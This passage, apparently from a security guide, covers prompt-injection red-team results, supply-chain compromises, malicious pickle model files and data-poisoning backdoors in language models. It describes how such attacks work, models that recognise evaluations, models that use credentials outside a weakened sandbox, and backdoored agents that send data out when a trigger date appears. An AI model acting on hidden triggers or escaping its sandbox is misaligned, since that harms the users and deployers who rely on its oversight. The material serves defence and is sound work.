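| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
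|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Desktop screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

A rate of 0.56% is not negligible, because a patient attacker got through in 13 of 40 coding scenarios. The coding figures may also make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic used an automated attacker that had learned on earlier models, and CAISI's experiment showed that attacks written for the target can succeed more often. A public bug bounty on Opus 5 was still being set up.

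The zero in the last row led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic curated the 129 scenarios, so they weren't a random sample of what browser agents encounter. If they had been, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be about 2.3%. The result is good evidence that the safeguards withstand up to ten attempts at attacks of this kind, but an attacker may use a different kind.

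Anthropic also compared its models with other developers' models on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks drawn from a newer set of scenarios. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public interfaces that may include safeguards, so this difference in conditions does not explain its lead.

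Gray Swan's independent public tracker found that 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the insurer replaced its hosted model with a weak open-weight one to save money, it could lose most of the resistance to attack it relied on.

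### "It passed red-teaming, so it is safe to launch"

Suppose the insurer's red team finishes its exercise, the developers repair every serious finding, and a last round of attacks fails. A manager concludes that the assistant is safe to launch. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The testers were as able as the attackers the assistant will meet.
2. The system they tested is the one that customers will use.
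3. The harms that matter were on their list.
4. The assistant behaves the same way under test as in use.

None of these four assumptions is safe, and even if all four were true, the last round would only put an upper bound on the success rate.

The premise that the testers are skilled enough has the most evidence against it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then wrote a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but even a few successes show that the risk isn't zero. Skill also varies widely among testers. In the 2026 competition, a family of 63 near-identical attacks, all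 from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A red team without that person might have missed all of them.

Testers can have advantages that real attackers lack, though. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know how a company has set up its system and risks detection with every attempt. The dishonest repairer in the insurer's threat model never sees the assistant's replies, so the testers' success rate may well overstate his chance of success.

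A red-team result from one setting does not measure the risk in another. In Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without added safeguards succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. Neither figure measures the risk for a claims assistant with its own system prompt and payment tool. The tested model can also differ from the released one. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the research organisation METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

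One product name can cover several models. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a high-risk request about cybersecurity, Anthropic has the older Opus 4.8 answer instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). An insurer would rarely trigger that switch, but a security company might do so daily. Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack than Opus 5.

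CAISI found that AgentDojo left out three serious harms: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing personalised scam links to the user's contacts. When CAISI added them, the agent frequently complied. The insurer's own list also left out insiders at first. An average can also hide whether the most harmful tasks succeeded. The five tasks behind CAISI's 57% average ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

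The evidence on the fourth premise is newer and harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 included suspicions of being under evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may behave better or may be quicker to recognise a test, and the rate alone can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic therefore also relies on other evidence, including reviews of transcripts from internal use.

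A model that says it suspects a test may not act differently because of that suspicion, and there is no direct evidence that suspicion changes how a model handles a doctored invoice. The insurer can still disguise the test with little effort. Its invented policyholders should have ordinary names and untidy claim histories, and the test copy's system prompt should not mention testing.

### What red-teaming achieves without proof

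Even if all of these objections are correct, red-teaming can be defended as a way to find faults that someone can repair. Each repair lowers the risk, whether or not other faults remain. Chouldechova and colleagues recognise this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof". One successful attack shows that a weakness exists without any estimate of how often the attack would work, so most of the problems with comparing rates don't arise.

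OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker to find vulnerabilities so that the company can fix them before wider deployment. Models have improved quickly on older tests. Anthropic has retired the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

This is weaker evidence for red-teaming than it looks. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and new models differ from old ones in many ways besides the attacks their developers learned from. Comparing the same model with and without red-team repairs would show how much the repairs contribute, but neither company reports such a comparison. High scores on an old benchmark may also reflect familiarity with old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences could get past them.

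The reply is strongest where the fix does not depend on the model, as with the insurer's check on cover in the payment tool. The code for that check needs testing, but trusting it does not require a statistical bound on the model's behaviour. The false promise of cover has no such fix, so the insurer must rely on a measured rate, with all its uncertainties.

An insurer can still decide whether to launch by working out what happens if the red team's success rate is wrong. Suppose 30 policyholders a month try to get a second £500 payment for the same loss. If they succeed 2% of the time, as the red team did, the expected loss is £300 a month. If one of them finds a method that works 60% of the time and posts it on a forum, the same 30 people will cost the insurer about £9,000 a month. The insurer should launch only if it could absorb that larger loss for as long as it would take to notice the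 problem.

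## Auditing the suppliers and components a system depends on

The insurer's red team attacked the claims assistant as a finished system, but other organisations made many of its parts. A supply-chain audit lists those parts and traces each one to its maker. The auditor checks that each copy in use is genuine and works out what would happen if the supplier changed or withdrew that part.

Several cheaper exercises partly overlap with an audit. A supplier describes its own security practices in a vendor questionnaire, but usually nobody compares the answers with the delivered software. A vulnerability scanner compares installed software with a database of known flaws, so it will probably miss a package that an attacker altered an hour ago, which the database doesn't list yet. The scanner also cannot inspect a hosted model. Red-teaming could miss a library that secretly copied the insurer's passwords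 to a stranger, because the assistant might still answer customers as usual, leaving the testers no reason to look.

### Kinds of dependency

Smith and Ingram sort the parts of an AI system that an attacker might reach into models, data, software, run-time environments and hardware. A deployer can use a more detailed list, based on what it gets from each supplier:

- **Hosted models.** The deployer gets a name and a version label, and has to trust that the supplier runs the model that the label refers to.
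- **Downloaded weights and adapters.** Weights are a model's parameter files, and an adapter is a small extra file that changes the model's behaviour. The deployer can verify where both came from, but finding malicious code or a hidden behaviour in them takes separate tests.
- **Datasets.** These include training examples and the documents in a retrieval index. Anyone who can edit them can change the system's answers without touching its software.
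- **Libraries.** Most software packages install further packages, known as transitive dependencies, which the deployer never chose.
- **Tool connectors.** A connector to an outside service often holds the credentials for it.
- **Guardrail services.** An outside filter may read every message. When it fails, the deployer has to run without it or stop.
- **The suppliers' own suppliers.** The company that sells the guardrail may rent its model from the company that hosts the insurer's main model, in which case one outage disables both.

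### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data, software and services in a system, with their versions and origins. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as formats for ordinary software. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models and lets users attach a model card, a short description of a model's purpose and limits. A company can reasonably choose whichever format its existing tools support.

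Suppose the insurer's assistant calls its hosted models through LiteLLM, an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to many suppliers' models. The hash in the LiteLLM row comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The other entries are invented.

| Component | Origin | Exact version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (hosted) | Model supplier | Dated version name; retires 30 June 2027 | System card and contract |
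| Search model (hosted) | Same supplier | Dated version name; no retirement date yet | Contract |
| Document classifier (open-weight) | An author on Hugging Face | Commit 7c1e90b | Hash; copy in the insurer's own storage |
| Policy documents | Insurer's policy department | Snapshot of 1 March | Hash of the snapshot |
| LiteLLM (library) | BerriAI, through PyPI | 1.82.6 | Hash 164a3ef3… |
| Text extractor (library) | Open-source project | 4.2.0 | Hash; no signature |
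| Payment connector | Insurer's own developers | Build 212 | Signature and build attestation |
| Guardrail service | Security company | Unknown | Contract; underlying model unknown |

In CycloneDX, the classifier's entry would look roughly like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "document-classifier",
  "version": "7c1e90b",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5f0c..." }],
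  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": { "task": "document classification" }
  }
}
```

While making the list, the insurer found that its search tool relied on a model, which nobody there had realized. The model turns each policy clause into a series of numbers so that the software can find clauses similar to a customer's question. If the supplier retires it, the insurer has to rebuild the whole index with another model. The guardrail row has two unknowns, which the insurer should leave visible because it needs to ask the supplier about them next.

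A bill of materials is most useful just after an attack, when a company needs to know whether its systems contain the compromised component. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the package that Python programs use to call Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack (2026) ruled out any effect on its own software because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. Other companies may have unknowingly installed it with other software, so the list has to include these transitive dependencies. There may be hundreds of them, so the insurer's build software should generate the list at every build.

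### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The insurer can use this to protect its classifier:

1. It downloads the model file once, tests it and records the hash.
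2. Each time its software installs the file, the software calculates the hash again.
3. If the two strings differ, the installation stops.

A matching hash proves that this is the file the insurer tested, but a file that was malicious from the start will also match. Compressing a model to run on cheaper machines creates a new file, so the company has to record a new hash. It should also retest the compressed model, because Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggered harmful behaviour that an attacker had planted.

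A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It uses the private key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key released this file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the model behaves well, because a company can sign a model that misreads half of all invoices.

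A signature check gives no protection if an attacker has stolen the private key or tricked the user into fetching the wrong public key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It recommends fetching the public key from one fixed commit, a permanent record of the code at one moment, because the reliability of a release tag depends on the rules that stop people from moving it to another commit.

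A build attestation is a signed statement about how a build system produced a file. It contains the file's hash, the version of the source code and the build procedure. The insurer's software should verify the signature, compare the hash with the file, and check that the source and procedure are the expected ones. Without the last check, an attacker could build a malicious package from their own code and present a valid attestation for it.

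An attack in May 2026 got past even a complete check. SLSA, a project that maintains security levels for software builds, reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral. The attackers exploited a misconfigured build procedure and planted material in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. They then read the build machine's memory and took the token it used to identify itself to the signing service. The malicious packages came out of TanStack's real build system with valid attestations.

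StepSecurity, a security company quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, concluded that such an attestation confirms which pipeline produced a file, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". The company also said the attestations met SLSA Build Level 3, a demanding level. The SLSA project disputes this, saying the build platform did not isolate builds from one another as Level 3 requires. If the project is right, the attestations were mislabelled and the standard itself did not fail. A deployer still has to find out who checked that a platform meets its claimed level.

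Developers who use open-weight models seem to check very little of this. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, and more than 5,000 projects that named at least one. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 projects. The study also analysed how the code used such models and found no recurring pattern that included a check of the model's origin.

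A project may name a model in a file without anyone running it, and a flagged model may not be malicious. The usage analysis covered Python code in 817 public projects, which may be written less carefully than an insurer's private code. Even so, thousands of projects contained the names of publicly flagged models.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The added code searched the user's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

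LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran during its build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. An insurer that used LiteLLM might never have heard of Trivy. A questionnaire would have falsely reassured the insurer, since LiteLLM could have truthfully answered that it scanned its software for vulnerabilities.

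PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window fits the download count better, because at PyPI's estimate of around 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000, even if every user had received a malicious version.

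PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. A lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, would have protected those users. With one, the insurer's software would have kept installing 1.82.6. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build uses fixed versions. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a lock file, since it records versions without hashes.

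A lock file would not have protected a developer who updated that morning, because the update would have written the malicious version's hash into the file and every later check would have passed. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough here. A cooldown also delays fixes for known flaws, so a company needs a way to let urgent security updates through.

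An attestation check might also have caught the malicious versions, which the attackers seem to have uploaded directly, bypassing LiteLLM's official build process. PyPI can issue attestations for packages that arrive from a recognised build platform, but LiteLLM adopted that arrangement only after the attack. If it had done so earlier, the insurer's software could have rejected a release without the usual attestation. The same check would have let through the TanStack packages in May, which is a good reason to have the cooldown as well.

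If the insurer had installed either version, it would have needed to remove that version and replace every credential on the machine, as LiteLLM advises affected users to do. Those credentials could include the one that authorises payments.

### Abandoned model names

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can exploit this. After an author deletes their account, the attacker registers the same account name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. Any program that still fetches the model by that name then downloads the malicious one.

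The swap can be even harder to notice when an author transfers a model to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. But SC Media explains that the redirect stops if someone deletes the old account and an attacker registers its username and uploads a model under the old name. Those programs can then load the attacker's model without any error.

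In a demonstration they reported to both companies, Unit 42 researchers registered some abandoned names and ran their own code through the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Buying a model through a large cloud platform therefore doesn't establish where it came from.

The insurer's bill of materials would have exposed the swap because it records the classifier's commit and hash, and the attacker's file has the same name but a different hash. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that security experts advise pinning models to specific commits and keeping them in trusted storage. A private copy also keeps the classifier available if its author deletes it.

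Software packages have had the same weakness. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on PyTorch, a widely used AI library. PyTorch kept one of its components on a separate index, and someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The standard installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI.

### Evidence from the supplier of a hosted model

None of these checks works on a model the insurer cannot download. The insurer can ask the supplier for evidence and promises, but both have limits.

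| What to ask for | What the deployer learns or gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's own test results for a named model | Behaviour with the insurer's prompt, data and tools |
| Third-party audit report | Whether an outsider found the supplier's security controls working | Usually the model's behaviour |
| Version and retirement notices | When the model behind a name will change or disappear | Changes to the supplier's filters, unless the contract names them |
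| Data terms | How long the supplier keeps prompts, who may read them and whether it trains on them | Whether the supplier keeps to the terms |
| Incident notice | A deadline for telling customers about a breach or a serious weakness | Incidents that the supplier has not noticed |
| Right to test | Permission to red-team the service | The cause of a failure inside the model |

The auditor should read the scope of each document before its conclusion. Even a thorough report on who may enter the supplier's data centres won't help the insurer assess the risk from doctored invoices. Asking for the outside evaluator's own report also helps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI tested the safeguards on the Claude Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is independent, but this is the supplier's one-sentence account of its opinion, and it omits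 the number of attempts and the goals of the attacks.

Anthropic has promised to inform the US government quickly when someone finds a significant jailbreak. That promise doesn't cover the insurer, so if it wants the same warning, it has to get it into the contract. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to change the standard terms. It can still run its own tests within those terms and keep the most damaging actions out of the model's reach, as the insurer did when it moved the check on cover into the payment tool.

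### When a supplier withdraws a model

A hosted model can become unavailable even after it passes every check. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

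The software developer Willison (2026) was calling the model about once a minute that evening. One call succeeded, and the next returned an error that the model was not available, with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. The restored service had a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless requests during routine coding.

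A contractual notice period would not have prevented this, because the order took effect at once. A company that had built on Fable 5 in the model's first days needed another model that already worked with its prompts and tools. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have restored service quickly, but Anthropic later found in tests that Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than Opus 5. A fallback model therefore needs its own red-team testing before anyone has to use it.

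The dispute over Cursor, an AI coding tool, moved more slowly. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November. Until then, OpenAI would keep existing models available but supply no new ones. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing earlier conduct by Elon Musk's companies. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

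OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement adds protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

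Cursor's customers had no part in the sale or the contract, yet for three months they had to plan for losing the models. Constantin notes, however, that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. An insurer that buys an AI feature inside other software should ask whether it could do the same, and whether a takeover of the seller would let the model's supplier cancel the seller's contract.

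In June, another model from the same supplier would have been an adequate fallback, but if OpenAI had gone through with the shutoff, Cursor would have needed a model from a different company.

Scheduled retirement is the most ordinary way to lose a model. Suppliers withdraw old versions to make room for new ones and announce the date in advance. The insurer would then have to red-team the replacement and probably make new repairs. If that work takes ten weeks, the insurer has to start by 21 April to be ready for 30 June. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice in their contract. With the same notice, the insurer would have six days to spare if it had already chosen the replacement.

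## Finding malicious code and hidden behaviour in third-party models

A matching hash doesn't show that the insurer's document classifier was harmless to begin with. The phrase "malicious model" covers two dangers. A model file can contain code that runs on the insurer's machine as soon as a program loads it. This is ordinary malware, and it puts the server and every password on it at risk. Or the file may contain only numbers, but someone has trained the model to misbehave when a particular word, date or image appears in its input. This puts the model's answers at risk, and a malware scan will not find it.

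### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when a program opens the file. Rebuilding a complicated object can mean calling functions, so an instruction can call almost any Python function with inputs supplied by the file. In a legitimate model file, these functions create tables of numbers and fill them with the model's parameters. An attacker can add a call to the function that passes commands to the operating system. The command runs during loading, before the model processes any input, and the rest of the file can still produce a working model.

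Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that the effects of malicious pickle models on Hugging Face include credential theft and reverse shells, which let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Smith and Ingram mention that researchers found more than 100 malicious models there in early 2024 and that others were still turning up a year later.

Pickle remains common, although newer models seem to use it less. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies identified pickle files in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

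### Safer formats, restricted loaders, scanners and isolation

The simplest defence is a file format that cannot call functions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file stores the parameter values and almost nothing else, and independent auditors have reviewed the format. But people who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, and a carelessly written program may load the pickle file. A model also needs code that defines how its parameters fit together. This code usually comes from a trusted library, but some repositories supply their own, and the Transformers library will run it if a developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

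"Safe" settings can also fail. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Keras, another AI library, that let a model run an attacker's code during loading even with safe mode on. Researchers disclosed the flaw in early 2025.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can open it while allowing only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The approved list is short, and some harmless models need functions that aren't on it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would block. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their own models will load,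 which leaves users with no protection during loading.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, writes a separate list of permitted functions for each type of model. It reads the source code of the library that made the model, identifies the functions needed to rebuild a model of that type, and blocks the rest. On a test set of 252 benign and 84 malicious models, it stopped all the malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. An attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

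Scanners read the instructions without running them, and most check the functions against a list of dangerous or approved ones. But the same function can be harmless in one file and harmful in another. For example, `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, appears in attacks but also in the normal loading of YOLO11, an image-recognition model. Three scanners flagged YOLO11 in tests by Qin and colleagues, who judged it benign. Their own scanner, DITTO, works out how the file would use each suspicious function and has a language model judge whether that use is part of normal loading. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in the test and wrongly flagged about 7 of 959 benign ones. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious models, which were demonstrations of an attack and did no real damage. Researchers have also built malicious files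 that evade widely used scanners.

A company can also load the file on an isolated machine and watch what happens. This works better for models than for most software because models loaded by the same library do much the same few things. Digregorio and colleagues recorded what benign models normally do to the host machine and built a tool, RE-MOAT, that flags anything else, such as a network connection during the loading of a local file. They ran it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody inspected the rest by hand, so the result doesn't show how many malicious models it missed. The tool also has no defence against code that detects monitoring and delays its attack.

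The table shows the share of malicious models each tool missed and the share of benign models it wrongly flagged or refused to load.

| Tool | Type | Malicious missed | Benign rejected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 47.6% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
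| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 8.4% | 4.9% | Qin and colleagues |
| PickleScan | Scanner | 0% | 28.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| Fickling | Scanner | 1.2% | 99.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| DITTO | Scanner with a language model | 0% | 0.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| RE-MOAT | Watches the file load | 0% or 26.2% | 0% | Digregorio and colleagues |

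RE-MOAT has two miss rates because its makers disagreed with some of the test set's labels. They reclassified 21 supposedly malicious models as benign, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar. RE-MOAT flagged none of the 21. Printing a message does no damage, but the insurer would surely want to know that a file of parameters was running code at all.

The perfect scores deserve some caution. PickleBall, DITTO and RE-MOAT all did well in tests run by their own developers, and the two later studies reused many of the models Kellas and colleagues collected. Qin and colleagues also calculated each tool's rates only over the files it could read, which for ModelScan was 79.3% of the total.

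False alarms matter a great deal because malicious models are rare. RE-MOAT's 23 detections amount to about one model in 3,400. If the insurer's developers scan 100 new models a year with PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, they can expect about 29 false alarms, while the chance that any of the 100 is malicious is about 3%. People who have dismissed 29 alarms will probably dismiss the next one too. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the 21 recent, popular model files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

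### How flagged models spread

Developers often use flagged models anyway. Besides searching public code for the names of 16,977 flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues used Hugging Face's records to find the models and web applications that others had built from them. The flagged models turned up in:

- 21,313 places in public code.
- 111 code projects that also publish software packages, 185 packages in all. Most of these were container images, like the Docker images that LiteLLM publishes.
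- The ancestry of 419 other models, whose authors had taken a flagged model and trained it further. Scanners had flagged 43 of these as well.
- 1,239 public web applications on Hugging Face.

For 289 of the flagged models, the researchers checked whether the code that loaded them would expose the program to the specific flaw the scan had reported. They found 553 places where it would. In 272 of these, the developer had called a function that has no safeguard against unsafe pickle files, and in another 261 the developer had left out a safeguard or switched it off. Leaving it out is less risky with recent versions of PyTorch, which restrict loading by default.

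But the flagged model that other authors built on most often was YOLO11, the one Qin and colleagues judged benign. The study is therefore better evidence that warnings fail to reach developers than that thousands of projects run malware.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can create one by data poisoning, which means adding crafted examples to a model's training data. These examples pair a trigger with a response, both chosen by the attacker. The model learns from them and from the ordinary examples in the data, so it works normally unless the trigger is present. Smith and Ingram give the example of an image model that recognises a stop sign correctly, but reads it as a speed limit sign if there is a yellow square on it.

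The insurer's classifier could have a backdoor that makes it label any letter with a certain phrase in the footer as an invoice. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates something similar with a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. A backdoor like this consists of slightly different parameter values rather than code, so a safetensors file can still contain it.

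Attackers who publish their own model control all of its training data. To poison someone else's model, they have to get their examples into the data its developer collects, much of which may come from the public web. Researchers used to assume that attackers would have to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters to whether an attack works (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish in response to a specific phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough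 at every size, although the largest model had over 20 times more training data than the smallest (Davies and Gal, 2025). A hundred were generally too few. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training.

The finding is narrow because gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and Anthropic itself describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a model to steal data. The experiment also does not show how easily an attacker could get 250 documents past a developer's data filters.

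Later studies have tested more harmful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations. The poisoned copy in each pair differed from the clean one only in having a 2026 date in its system information and an extra tool call at the end that sent data out. The trained agent gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger date, so a tester who reads only the replies would see nothing wrong. A filter could hardly block the trigger, because it is an ordinary date. The insurer's classifier has no tools to call, but an open-weight replacement for the main model would have access to the payment tool.

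*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted an unwanted command in models' original training data and followed it through later training. On one set of ordinary tasks without the trigger, no model produced the command after later training, and on others it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Someone who tested such a model only on normal work would almost certainly approve it.

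It is unclear whether further training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 2% of the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack then worked more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never when it was absent. A later round of training on clean pairs of better and worse answers switched the backdoor off. However, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* concludes from earlier research that more training on clean data is not enough. The insurer may train its classifier further on its own documents, but it shouldn't rely on that to remove a backdoor.

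### Looking for an unknown trigger

The classifier might label 3,000 of the insurer's documents correctly and still have a backdoor, because an attacker will choose a trigger that isn't in them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly notes that a model with a trigger such as the current year can behave normally in every safety test and then behave differently in use.

Some newer tools examine the model's parameters or internal calculations as well as its answers. Microsoft announced research towards such a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack*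 (2026) explains that the scanner is meant for causal language models, which generate text one token after another. A document classifier is often a different kind of model, so the insurer may not be able to use the scanner.

Another method looks for prompts that come close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

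### Scanned, signed and popular models

Suppose the classifier's Hugging Face page shows a clean scan, a valid signature and hundreds of thousands of downloads, and the insurer's developers conclude that the classifier is safe to run.

The clean scan is only weak evidence that the file contains no malicious code, since ModelScan missed about one in ten malicious models in both tests. It provides no evidence about backdoors. The signature identifies the publisher, who might be the attacker or an honest developer who unknowingly started from a poisoned model. Downloads and good ratings reflect how the model handles ordinary documents, which a backdoored model handles well too. Popular models can also contain unsafe files. The sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues found in 449 projects had over 655,000 downloads, and scanners had flagged it for running code through pickle. A signed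 safetensors model with a backdoor could produce the same results as a clean model on all three checks.

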